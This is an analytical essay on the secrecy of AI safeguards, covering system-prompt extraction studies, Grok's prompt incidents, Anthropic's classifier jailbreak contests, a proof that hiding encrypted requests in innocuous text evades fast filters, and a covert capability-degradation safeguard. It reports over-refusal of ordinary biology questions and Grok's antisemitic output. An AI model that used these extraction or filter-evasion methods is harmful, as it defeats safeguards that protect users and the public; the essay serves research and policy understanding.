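A user can also learn much of a prompt without seeing it. *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, guidance from OWASP, a nonprofit that catalogs software risks, warns that attackers can almost certainly work out many of a prompt's rules by using an application and watching how it responds. If a bank's chatbot gives the same refusal to every question about another customer, anyone can guess the rule.

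A popular chatbot also uses much the same prompt for millions of people, and anyone who extracts it can post it for everyone else. If only one attempt in 10,000 succeeds and the attempts are independent, the chance that 100,000 attempts all fail is about e^(−10), or one in 22,000. Volunteers already share what they find. An article from the technology publisher O'Reilly describes a public archive where Ásgeir Thor Johnson collects chatbots' prompts so that readers can follow the changes.

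### How often researchers recover prompts

Early studies focused on custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that outside developers configure with their own instructions. *Assessing Prompt Injection Risks in 200+ Custom GPTs* (2023) reported a success rate of 97.2 percent. *A Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Custom GPTs' Vulnerabilities in the OpenAI Ecosystem* (2025) found rates between 88.5 and 95.3 percent, depending on the application category.

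Yang and colleagues tested 200 applications on each of six platforms run by OpenAI, Quora, ByteDance, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. They recovered prompts from 1,064 of the 1,200 applications, with rates ranging from 81 to 93.5 percent by platform. When they could not ask a developer to confirm a result, they counted it only if at least seven of ten attempts gave consistent content and two researchers separately agreed. About 52 percent of the developers whose prompts leaked had included instructions against disclosing them. Alibaba and Baidu classified the leaks as medium-severity vulnerabilities. OpenAI's public policy is that model safety issues do not suit a bug bounty program because they are not separate bugs that it can fix directly.

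These figures mostly concern applications that outside developers built. The evidence about the large companies' own prompts is weaker than it first appears. *Just Ask* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reported recovering the system prompts of all 41 commercial models tested. But the researchers counted a success when different attempts gave similar answers, and only Grok supplied its actual text. About 68 percent of the results contained little more than the model's identity and general principles such as being helpful. Similar answers can also be wrong, and 11 of the 41 models named the wrong company as their developer. The researchers reached the models through APIs, the interfaces that companies provide for other people's software. Anthropic does not apply its chat prompt to its API, so in some cases there may have been no company prompt to recover.

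The controlled tests are more convincing because the researchers knew the real prompts. The table shows how close the recovered text was in meaning to the original, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Model | No protection | "Do not reveal" instruction | Detailed defensive instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.600 | 0.616 | 0.507 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.783 | 0.754 | 0.612 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.702 | 0.652 | 0.578 |
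| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.790 | 0.682 | 0.651 |

The simple instruction lowered the average by only 6 percent and had no effect on Claude. Describing the known extraction techniques to the model lowered the average by 18 percent. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested prompts that contained three secrets and no protective instructions. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 each disclosed all three within ten rounds. Claude Sonnet 4.6 took longer, but it disclosed all three in a test of 300 rounds.

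None of these studies covered GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5, and defenses are improving. Yang and colleagues built a defense that keeps the model's attention on the protective sentence. It matched the best earlier defenses and interfered much less with the application's normal work. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) describes a filter that reads only incoming messages. It cut leakage substantially, but the tests used small models such as GPT-2 and LLaMA 3.2. Such defenses may make a prompt's exact words harder to copy, but users will still see the behavior they produce.

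### Keeping keys and controls out of the prompt

OWASP advises developers not to treat a system prompt as a secret or use it as a security control. The advice about secrecy mostly concerns passwords and similar credentials. In Yang and colleagues' study, 1.6 percent of the leaked prompts contained them. One popular travel application leaked its key for a mapping service. This was a true key in Kerckhoffs's sense, and the developer could replace it, but should have stored it where the model could not read it.

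OWASP gives the example of a bank chatbot whose prompt limits transactions to $5,000 a day. A customer who learns the figure gains very little if the bank's own software enforces the limit. But if only the prompt enforces it, a customer may be able to persuade the model to ignore it, perhaps without ever seeing the prompt. OWASP therefore recommends running permission checks outside the model and using an independent system to inspect its answers.

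An AI company cannot turn all its safety rules into checks of this kind, because no fixed limit separates a biology lesson from help with a weapon. It can use a classifier to tell them apart, and keep the system prompt for rules where an occasional failure does less harm.

A leaked prompt can still help an attacker. In 0.8 percent of Yang and colleagues' cases, the text included internal instructions, mainly one platform's rules for resisting jailbreaks, from which an attacker can learn what to work around. But if reading those rules is enough to defeat them, the platform was relying on a secret that attackers could probably get.

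### Which companies publish their prompts

Anthropic began publishing the prompts for its Claude chatbot in August 2024. Simon Willison, a programmer who has followed published and leaked prompts closely, welcomed them in *Anthropic Release Notes* (2024) as a kind of documentation that providers had never thought to write. xAI, the company behind Grok, did the same as Anthropic in May 2025. When the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) compared eight companies that November, only Anthropic and xAI published prompts for their leading systems. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba did not.

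Anthropic and xAI both publish system prompts, but they disclose less than that suggests. According to Anthropic's *System prompts* page in late November 2026, the company publishes one version of the core prompt for current models, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off. It uses unpublished versions in other chats. xAI posts its prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code. In September 2026, its page there showed changes to other projects that month but no updates to the prompts since November 18, 2025. By April, Willison (2026) was already calling Anthropic the only major AI lab to publish the prompts for its chat systems.

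Companies are more open about coding tools, which run partly on the customer's computer. Zheng and colleagues could read the prompts of OpenAI's and Google's command-line tools in the tools' public source code. In July 2026, xAI released the code of its coding agent, including the prompts. Willison noticed that one of these prompts still contains an instruction not to reveal it.

Evaluators may see system prompts that the public does not. Under the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, companies should include the system prompt in a report on each model that presents systemic risk, and evaluation teams should receive it too.

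### What happened to Grok in 2025

In February 2025 a user posted screenshots of an instruction in the prompt of xAI's new Grok 3 model to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Musk owns xAI. VentureBeat credited the discovery to an X user called Wyatt Walls. xAI did not yet publish its prompts on GitHub, but it did not stop Grok from showing them to users. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reports that, according to xAI cofounder Igor Babuschkin, an employee had made the change without asking anyone, and the company reversed it as soon as people pointed it out. Babuschkin thought the system was working as it should. That view was reasonable in this case, since any reader could recognize the fault and xAI could remove it at once.

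The next change came to light when Grok began to raise claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, someone had altered the prompt of the Grok account that replies to posts on X. xAI called the change unauthorized but did not say who was responsible (Neowin, 2025). Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that the person had bypassed the company's review process. xAI promised to publish its prompts, tighten the review and have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock. Grok had also questioned the accepted death toll of the Holocaust, and xAI had not said whether the same change was to blame (The Decoder, 2025). Outsiders could not check because they had no dated record of the prompt.

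On July 7, 2025, xAI changed Grok's system prompt to tell it to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and not to avoid politically incorrect claims that it could substantiate. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported the new wording the next morning. Users had noticed Grok's answers moving to the right, and Lucas Hansen of the nonprofit CivAI could point to a specific change in the prompt as the likely reason.

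The more serious failure that week had a different cause. According to the company's account in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, an update to other code at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7 brought back a set of old instructions for the Grok account on X. Grok posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". The update was live for 16 hours.

xAI ran experiments to find out which lines were responsible. Its statement, which Willison (2025) preserved, blames three of them. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering. The third asked it to reply "just like a human" and keep the reply engaging. Together, xAI concluded, they had led Grok to put engaging replies ahead of its values and to reinforce hate speech already in a thread.

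Willison (2025), in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, pointed out that the line about offending people did not appear anywhere in the history of xAI's published prompts. Anyone who checked that history on July 8 would have found the instruction about politically incorrect claims and might reasonably, but wrongly, have blamed it. xAI was updating the public copy by hand, and Willison urged the company to automate the process.

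Publishing the system prompt worked better a week later. Grok 4 had been searching for Musk's posts before answering some questions, and it had given its surname as Hitler. xAI corrected both problems by changing the prompt, and Willison could quote the exact lines it added, including an instruction not to trust outside sources about Grok's identity. He could also see that xAI later added three words to one of the new instructions.

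### Whether good wording means good behavior

Even if hiding a prompt adds little protection, publishing a sensible one does not show that a system is safe. Grok's published rules, for example, forbade helping anyone to exploit children sexually and gave that prohibition the highest priority, but in January 2026 the company was under investigation over explicit AI-generated images of women and children. Common Sense Media (2026), which assesses technology for families, judged Grok unsafe for teenagers, citing its weak guardrails. Ars Technica's *Grok assumes users seeking images of underage girls have "good intent"* identified a possible weakness in the same rules, which told the model to "assume good intent" when users asked for images of young women. Publishing the rules allowed critics to object to specific instructions, but it did not make the prohibition effective.

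Neumann and colleagues looked for a more general answer in 287 papers from 2022 to 2025. They sorted the papers' claims about system prompts under eight goals, including alignment, stability and security, and found disagreement throughout. Some studies found that ranking instructions by priority kept a model's behavior consistent. In others, models followed low-priority instructions more reliably than high-priority ones, lost track of rules in long conversations or behaved differently when the rules were reordered. The review did not repeat the experiments, and it may understate how well the models of late 2026 follow instructions. Neumann and colleagues doubt that better models will resolve the disagreement, because the prompt is only one of several layers that determine a model's answer.

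xAI's investigation in July supports them. The company had the model and the full text of the prompt, and it still needed experiments to find out which lines had done the damage. A reviewer would probably have approved the request for engaging, human-sounding replies. The wording plainly had a large effect, since a few sentences changed Grok's behavior overnight, but reading it was a poor way to predict what the effect would be.

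Governments have begun to accept system prompts as evidence. A July 2025 US executive order requires the AI models that federal agencies buy to be ideologically neutral, and lets vendors show this partly by disclosing the system prompt. The guidance that followed in December mentions prompts in several places, but not in its section on model evaluations. Neumann and colleagues warn of a "compliance illusion", in which the prompt satisfies the regulator but the model behaves differently. In *Making AI Safe Requires More Than Constraining Its Instructions* (2026), an essay for Tech Policy Press, they add that a company could write a prompt to please regulators while using further training to produce other behavior.

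### What an outsider can infer

A hidden system prompt gives an outsider almost no evidence of how good the safeguard is. The prompt may be excellent, but its secrecy is a weak defense, given how often researchers have recovered such prompts. A recovered copy is some evidence of what the prompt contains, though it may be paraphrased, outdated or partly invented.

A published prompt shows what the company wants the model to do, or at least what it is willing to ask for publicly. Outsiders can test whether the model follows each rule and complain when it doesn't, but they cannot assume that the same text governs every conversation. Anthropic publishes only one of several versions, and at first it altered the prompt for some requests to Claude Fable 5 without telling the user. xAI's worst failure involved lines it had not published. A cryptographic commitment could hold a provider to a particular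 text, but it would not ensure that the model follows it.

With a dated history, an outsider can also check whether behavior changed when the text did. Willison used Anthropic's archive to compare the prompts for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 line by line. If a chatbot's answers change suddenly and the history has no matching entry, either something other than the prompt caused the change or the company changed the prompt without publishing it. A long gap is harder to interpret. The nearly ten months without an update to xAI's prompts could mean that the company had not changed them or that it had stopped publishing them.

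Neumann and colleagues want companies to record the reason for each change, where it applies and who approved it. They also want companies to repeat their tests, including those for needless refusals, after every update. A history that included the test results would let readers see whether a new sentence had worked as the company intended.

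## Hidden classifiers

A chatbot can repeat its system prompt to a user, but a classifier returns only a decision, so outsiders have to infer its rules from what it blocks. Outsiders know much more about Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers because the company has published two papers about them, a redacted report on a deployed version, and the results of a public contest to break them.

### From written rules to a blocked answer

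*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) described the first version, which starts from a constitution, as the Fable 5 biology classifier does. Its rules on chemical weapons, for example, permit explanations of high-school chemistry but not help with purifying restricted chemicals. A language model without the usual training to refuse then writes requests and answers in each category. The researchers translate and paraphrase these examples, rewrite some in the style of known jailbreaks, and add harmless questions from contractors.

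They train an input classifier and an output classifier on this material. After each token (a word or part of a word) that the main model writes, the output classifier estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. It has to detect a harmful answer early because the system can stop an answer partway but cannot take back what the user has already read.

To set the thresholds, the researchers tried many combinations and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on false positives. Under one limit, the classifiers could block at most an extra 0.5 percent of harmless multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations.

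Anthropic also reviews conversations afterward, using classifiers that can be larger and slower because no user is waiting for them. A newer method has the main model assess its own conversations. After each answer, the system adds a short instruction, and the model returns a type of harm, a priority for human review and a one-sentence explanation. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested this method on Claude Fable 5. At a false positive rate of 1 percent, it flagged 78 percent of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94 percent of the high-priority ones. These figures measure agreement with another Anthropic classifier, so they don't count any harm that both missed. However, the method has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not found.

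### What Anthropic published and withheld

Sharma and colleagues published their training method, its central formula, a constitution for chemical weapons, the running costs and the test results. They omitted "certain details to preserve system security".

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) covers the classifiers the company deployed that May to guard against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The public version leaves out proprietary information, preliminary analyses that might change, and information that could help attackers. Only the last omission protects the classifiers. Anthropic also withheld its detailed threat models and its account of how the safeguards work on other companies' platforms.

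The rules and training examples would probably help an attacker more than the threshold would, because they show what the classifier has learned to allow.

### Thousands of hours of testing

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a single method that would get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions. About 183 people took an active part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours over two months (plausible range 3,242 to 7,417). None of their 113 reports described a method that got answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

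The researchers had described the system's architecture to the participants and told them which of their answers counted as successes, so the prototype's strength did not depend on keeping the architecture secret. But the prototype refused about 44 percent of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which made it impractical to release.

The researchers then built a more practical version with a narrower constitution that covered only chemical weapons. In automated tests it blocked 95 percent of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14 percent for the model alone. It used 23.7 percent more computation and raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations, an increase that was not statistically significant. The thousands of hours of testing and the low refusal rate come from different systems. When the researchers applied the improved method to the prototype's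 broader constitution, the false positive rate was about 1.74 percent.

In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a system meant to block answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. According to its post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people spent roughly 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got the system to answer all eight questions in the first five days. Four participants did in the last two days, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Each of the four needed an estimated 33 hours or more, and the average was 50.

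The contest made the attackers' work easier in some ways. Anthropic did not update the classifiers during the week, and an automated grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas someone trying to make a weapon would have to test the instructions in practice. But the classifiers Anthropic deployed in May were smaller than those in the contest and had a lower target for false positives, and the company warned that they might be less robust.

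Its automated tests were more encouraging. The new classifiers blocked 98.3 percent of a set of successful attacks from earlier testing, while the older system blocked 93.1 percent. But the attackers had designed those attacks to defeat an earlier system, so the result is weak evidence of what they could do against the new one.

### The 2026 successor

Further tests showed that attackers could make a request or an answer look harmless on its own. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, responded with an "exchange classifier", which scores the answer together with the request. It was more robust but needed 50% more computation.

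To reduce computation, Cunningham and colleagues added a probe, a simple calculation on the main model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it writes. The model produces these numbers anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. It screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a larger classifier. The system then combines the two scores, giving the probe a weight of 0.55 and the classifier 0.45. They published these weights but gave no numerical thresholds in the paper's main text.

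The table compares the four designs tested. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that got the system to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

| Design | Attack attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Share of real traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100 |
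| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small and large exchange classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then larger classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The cost clearly fell. Anthropic estimates that the final system adds only about 1 percent to the cost of running a large model. The company also reports that refusals fell 87 percent, from 0.38 to 0.05 percent, but the 0.38 figure comes from the 2025 paper. The table lists the older design at 0.073 percent, which makes the drop about a third.

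The improvement in security is less certain. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system, and nobody found a universal jailbreak. But a system no better than the oldest design would still have revealed at most one high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 independent attempts about 12 percent of the time, and one no better than the design in the third row would have done so about 48 percent of the time. A bounty program can also miss universal jailbreaks. Participants found none for the design in the third row, but experts outside the program did, with considerable effort and automated tools. Government institutes also tested some versions.

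The classifiers that Anthropic introduced with Fable 5 in June 2026 cover more subjects, including cybersecurity. Testers in a bounty program found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours. Anthropic still thinks that preventing all such jailbreaks is probably impossible, and aims to make the remaining ones slow and costly enough that it can detect them before anyone uses them at scale.

### Why most flags are wrong

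If 100 of 10 million requests are harmful, a classifier that detects 95 percent of harmful requests catches 95. If its false positive rate is 0.1 percent, it also flags about 10,000 harmless requests, so fewer than one in 100 flags is correct.

Raising the threshold makes a larger share of flags correct but lets more harmful requests through. If a higher threshold cuts the false positive rate to 0.02 percent and detection to 80 percent, the classifier produces about 2,080 flags, of which 80 are correct, but it misses 20 harmful requests instead of five.

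These numbers limit what a provider can reasonably do after a flag. Sending a request to a weaker model does an honest user fairly little harm. But if the provider in the first example closed accounts after a single flag, and every request came from a different person, it would shut out about 105 honest users for every attacker. A further check reduces this problem. In the 2026 system, the probe sends about 5.5 percent of exchanges, or 550,000 out of 10 million, to the larger classifier, which clears nearly all of them. The probe can therefore use a low threshold without causing many refusals.

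Providers can measure a classifier's false positive rate much better than its detection rate. Harmful requests are so rare that the false positive rate is nearly the same as the share of ordinary traffic the classifier blocks, which a provider can count. Providers can't count the harmful requests they unknowingly missed, so detection rates such as 95 percent come from collections of test attacks, and a real attacker can keep trying until something works.

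Repeated flags on one account do not reliably identify an attacker. Errors are concentrated among people who ask about certain subjects, so a biology student could easily collect more flags than a careful attacker. If errors instead occurred at random at a rate of 0.1 percent, an honest user who sent 100 requests would have only about a 1 in 6,500 chance of three or more flags. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* reports a test in which Fable 5's safeguards blocked 43 of 120 ordinary academic questions, including all 15 on high-school biology and 11 of 15 on virology, but none of the 45 on mathematics, philosophy and econometrics.

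The test was small and covered the classifier at only one point in time. The biology blocks were treated as calibration errors, although Anthropic had deliberately blocked almost all biology at launch. An outsider can use a test like this to find out roughly what a classifier blocks, but not whether the company intended those blocks.

### How secrecy wears away

Each visible block reveals at most one bit of information, in Shannon's sense, about the boundary between permitted and restricted content, and less if the result was predictable. A classifier is far too complex for anyone to reconstruct completely this way, but an attacker needs only one useful gap, and participants in the February 2025 contest had more than 300,000 exchanges with the system. Attackers can also learn from one another's results, and McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026) found in *STACK* that weaknesses discovered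 in a substitute system can carry over to the real one.

Findings about a hidden classifier also go out of date when the provider changes it. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that the day after Fable 5's release, the question "What is protein?" caused a switch to a weaker model, but shortly afterward the same question received a normal answer.

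Anthropic can add new attacks to a classifier's training much faster than it can rewrite the rules. In 2025, it estimated that creating a new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one or two hours, although deployment could take days. In one experiment, the company trained a classifier on variations of attacks from the first half of a testing program. The success rate of attacks from the second half fell from 11 to 0.53 percent, but the false positive rate on one set of advanced biology questions rose from 17.9 to 21.5 percent.

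Anthropic expected effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks to be available on no more than about 10 to 20% of days. Its safety case therefore allowed for regular failures and relied on finding and fixing them quickly. The company pays for reports of jailbreaks and hires firms to monitor public forums and black markets. These measures work less well against an attacker who finds a jailbreak and keeps it secret.

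A repair can be effective against a known attack. Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that, in more than 99 percent of cases, a new classifier blocked the technique that had led the US government to impose export controls on the models. That figure does not cover unreported techniques.

Anthropic moved the boundary again with Fable 5.1 in September, choosing a wider safety margin for cybersecurity because the model had become more capable. In November, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that Fable 5.2 had blocked 55 percent fewer requests in early tests, and that Anthropic considered its safeguards as strong as before. Customers can check the first claim against their own experience, but checking the second requires attacks that most of them cannot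 or should not attempt.

### Whether a classifier can have a key

A classifier would have a key in Kerckhoffs's sense only if part of it were a random secret that the provider could easily replace without making the classifier worse. One proposal is modeled on how websites store passwords. A website adds a random value, called a salt, to each password before scrambling it, so an attacker cannot prepare one table of scrambled passwords and use it everywhere.

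Many companies build products on the same open model, so an attacker can prepare a jailbreak once and reuse it. Vörös's *Locking it down* describes a defense called "LLM salting", developed at the security company Sophos, which gives a copy of the model some extra training to change the internal pattern associated with refusing. The researchers began with 300 jailbreaks that always worked on the original versions of two models. After salting, the success rate fell to 2.75 percent on LLaMA-2-7B-Chat and 1.35 percent on Vicuna-7B. On LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, ordinary extra training or a changed system prompt left the success rate at around 40 to 60 percent. Salting did not measurably change either model's score on a general knowledge test.

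These are small, old models, and the researchers tested only one type of attack. They had prepared the jailbreaks for the unsalted models and did not report results for attacks made directly against a salted one. Salting also changes the model's own refusals rather than a separate classifier.

Even if the results hold for larger models, a salt serves a different purpose from a key. A password salt need not be secret, because its purpose is to make attackers repeat their work for each target. Salting therefore helps much more when hundreds of companies run copies of the same model than when millions of people use one hosted system, which an attacker can work on directly. The provider could run many salted versions, but it would have to test each of them.

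A provider could instead vary the safeguard slightly at random for each request, for example by changing the threshold. McKenzie and colleagues mention a related defense that combines the results from several altered copies of a prompt. Randomness makes any single attempt less reliable, but the attacker can try again. An attack that works 5 percent of the time has about a 92 percent chance of working at least once in 50 independent attempts. Randomness is therefore much more useful if the provider suspends accounts after a few suspicious requests.

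A developer could also train several classifiers and secretly switch between them. Cunningham and colleagues found that two separate classifiers ranked jailbreak attempts more similarly than a classifier and a probe did, so an attack that defeated one classifier would often defeat its replacement. This problem is hard to avoid because, unlike two cipher keys, two good classifiers have to agree about almost every request. Whether a request is harmful does not depend on which classifier scores it.

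### Why a cheap filter cannot catch everything

A theoretical result limits what filters of this kind can do, whether or not they are secret. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) considers a filter that runs much faster than the model it protects and cannot see inside it. Providers have good reason to want a filter that uses much less computation than the model. If the filter were as powerful as the model, they could use it in the model's place, and they would also have to make sure the filter itself was safe.

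The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which someone can create quickly but others can solve only through a long series of steps. The version in the paper starts with two large secret primes, p and q, and their product n. The solution is

r^(2^t) mod n

for a random number r. Without the primes, the best known approach is to square r repeatedly, t times in a row, and using more computers does not speed this up. The person who chose the primes can take a shortcut by first reducing the exponent 2^t modulo (p − 1)(q − 1).

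An attacker encrypts a harmful request, using the solution to a puzzle as the key. The attacker then hides the puzzle and the encrypted request in text generated by a language model. The model normally uses random numbers to choose between possible words, and the attacker replaces those numbers with the hidden data. The resulting text is practically indistinguishable from an innocent prompt. The protected model recovers the data, spends the time needed to solve the puzzle, decrypts the request and follows it. A filter without enough time to solve the puzzle cannot detect the request.

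Theorem 1 generalizes this. If time-lock puzzles exist, then for any source of sufficiently varied innocent prompts, there is a model and a source of harmful prompts that no filter much faster than the model can tell apart from the innocent ones. Keeping the filter's design secret would not help, because the attacker does not need to know anything about the filter. The same prompts get past every filter that is too fast to solve the puzzle.

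The result's main weakness as a guide to practice is that the model in the proof is built to search for hidden puzzles and obey what it finds. Ball and colleagues accept that this is contrived. They argue that cryptographers have often seen artificial-looking weaknesses turn into real attacks, but the theorem does not show that Claude or any other existing model behaves this way. It also does not establish how many real attacks a low-compute filter would miss, so it is consistent with a classifier that stops almost every attacker.

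Theorem 4 shows that a model's harmful answers can be indistinguishable from safe ones, even to a filter that uses more computing time than the model, as long as the filter doesn't have enough to break the cryptography. The theorem applies only when the harm itself is very hard to recognize, as in the paper's example of a complex business plan that quietly recommends excluding certain customers. It does not apply if a filter can easily tell that an answer contains instructions for a weapon.

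Theorem 1 also does not rule out a filter that has access to the model's internal activations. The probe in Anthropic's 2026 system takes little compute itself, but it uses the results of the main model's computation. If the model had solved a puzzle and recovered a harmful request, its activations might show signs of this, though a simple probe might not detect them.

Anthropic keeps conversations with Fable 5 and similarly capable models for 30 days, which gives later reviewers more time. A reviewer with as much computing power as the model could in principle solve the same puzzle in that period, but the attacker would already have the answer.

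## Interventions that users cannot see

When a classifier openly blocks a request, an honest user learns that a safeguard has acted, and an attacker learns something about the classifier's boundary. An invisible intervention is a safeguard that changes the output without telling the user. In an unusually well-documented case from June 2026, Anthropic tried to use one to keep this information from both honest users and attackers. If someone asked Claude Fable 5 for certain kinds of help with building advanced AI models, it would still answer, but a safeguard would secretly make the answer less useful. Anthropic dropped the plan within two days.

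### What Anthropic first announced

Anthropic disclosed the measure in a short passage of the 319-page system card published with the model on June 9. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quoted the passage the next day, but the current card no longer contains it. The safeguard applied to "requests targeting frontier LLM development", such as work on pretraining pipelines (the software behind the first and largest stage of training), training across many computers, or AI chip design. Anthropic used visible safeguards for cybersecurity, biology and attempts to copy the model by training on its answers. For frontier development, users would see nothing, and Fable 5 would not switch to another model. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 percent of organizations.

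The card named three techniques as examples. Prompt modification changes the text the model receives, for instance by adding an instruction. A steering vector is a set of numbers the provider adds to the model's activations to push its behavior in a chosen direction. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning retrains only a small number of weights. Any of these can produce a fluent answer that looks like the model's best effort. Anthropic did not give the size of the effect. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a further passage in which Anthropic expected little change in the model's behavior outside this one area and wrote that Claude would "still respond helpfully". So Anthropic disclosed that the safeguard existed and roughly how it might work, but hid its exact boundary and whether it had acted on a given request.

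The revised card still explains that Anthropic acted because it feared Claude would help other developers build systems as risky as its own, possibly without comparable safeguards, although it was unsure how serious this risk was. Anthropic's terms already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models, but automatic enforcement would also apply to companies willing to break those terms. After the reversal, a spokesperson told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*) that the company also did not want foreign adversaries to use Claude to optimize their own chips.

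Early prototypes of the safeguard caused repeated reasoning failures in Mythos 5. The model also showed apparent distress, so Anthropic studied the failures as a question of model welfare. The version it released did not increase signs of distress. The prototypes show that a measure meant to weaken one kind of answer can disrupt the model's reasoning in ways its designers did not intend. Anthropic found this fault during development, but if a similar one had appeared after release, customers would have had no sign that a safeguard was responsible.

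### The objections and the reversal

Jonathon Ready, who runs a small travel app, was among the first to object. In *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, the post Willison had linked to, Ready (2026) explained that he had trained some of the app's search models himself. Many ordinary software companies now do such work, and he could not tell where it became frontier development. If Claude gave him bad advice, he could not tell whether the cause was a hidden policy, a model error, or an unsolvable problem.

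Other critics disagreed about how much was wrong with the safeguards. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, accepted the visible filters. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, he called Anthropic "intellectually consistent" for using them, even though they could frustrate users. But he objected to the frontier-development safeguard, and *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quoted him calling the covert loss of access "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, thought the "secret sabotage" would strengthen the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopoly.

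Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast.ai opposed the restriction itself. He argued that Anthropic could keep using its best model for frontier research while weakening it for everyone else, so the frontier would keep advancing and Anthropic would gain power over its rivals. He proposed that the company with the leading model should give others access to it but not use it for frontier work itself. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic had legitimate reasons, competitive or safety-related, to restrict rivals. He considered only the hidden method a serious mistake, so telling users about the restriction would resolve his objection but not Howard's.

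On June 10 Anthropic told reporters that it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and apologized. It said flagged requests would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, and developers using the API would receive a reason for each refusal. The next day it revised the system card. The changelog records the new behavior and the removal of a footnote about the alignment of models under the old safeguards, but it does not reproduce the old text. Some press accounts also confused the old safeguards with the new ones. Quiroz-Gutierrez described the hidden safeguards as a switch to a less capable model, which the original card had explicitly ruled out.

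Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, recorded the company's explanation that visible safeguards take time to build because users can probe them, so they have to be robust. Anthropic said it could target an invisible safeguard more narrowly and release the model quickly "with very few false positives". Willison welcomed the notice but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusal altogether.

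### How much protection the hiding gave

Anthropic's argument is sound but incomplete. When a block is visible, an attacker can reword a request until the notice disappears. The provider therefore also blocks harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones, as Anthropic did with biology. An attacker who cannot see the blocks doesn't know which wording worked, so the provider can block fewer harmless requests.

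The size of the advantage depends on how easily the attacker can judge an answer. Suppose the safeguard cuts a rival company's success rate on some task from 80 to 40 percent. If the block is visible, the rival needs only one request to learn that the safeguard acted. If it is hidden, the rival has to try similar tasks and check the results. Assuming it knows both rates and the attempts are independent, it needs eight or nine attempts on average to reach 20-to-1 odds on which rate applies. Testing 100 rewordings would then take 800 or 900 checked answers instead of 100 requests. This would slow a rival down, but a company that trains large models has engineers and automated tests that could check the answers. Ready would have had to do the same work to find out whether a safeguard was giving him bad advice, and he had less reason to suspect one.

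Someone seeking a biological weapon would find it much harder than an AI company to check whether an answer had been weakened. Testing a set of instructions takes materials, skill and time, and may attract attention. A hidden safeguard would therefore slow this attacker much more. Yet Anthropic used visible safeguards for biology and a hidden one for software and chip design. There is good reason not to hide the biology safeguards, because deliberately weakened laboratory advice could hurt an honest researcher who followed it. But the case for hiding the software and chip design safeguard is weaker, because attackers in those fields can often measure whether an answer works.

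The claim about false positives is also hard to assess, because the rate can be low even when a large share of interventions are mistaken. If half of the affected 0.03 percent of traffic came from people doing permitted work, the false positive rate would be only about 0.015 percent. Anthropic did not publish the share of interventions that were mistaken, and users could not help estimate it because they did not know when the safeguard had acted.

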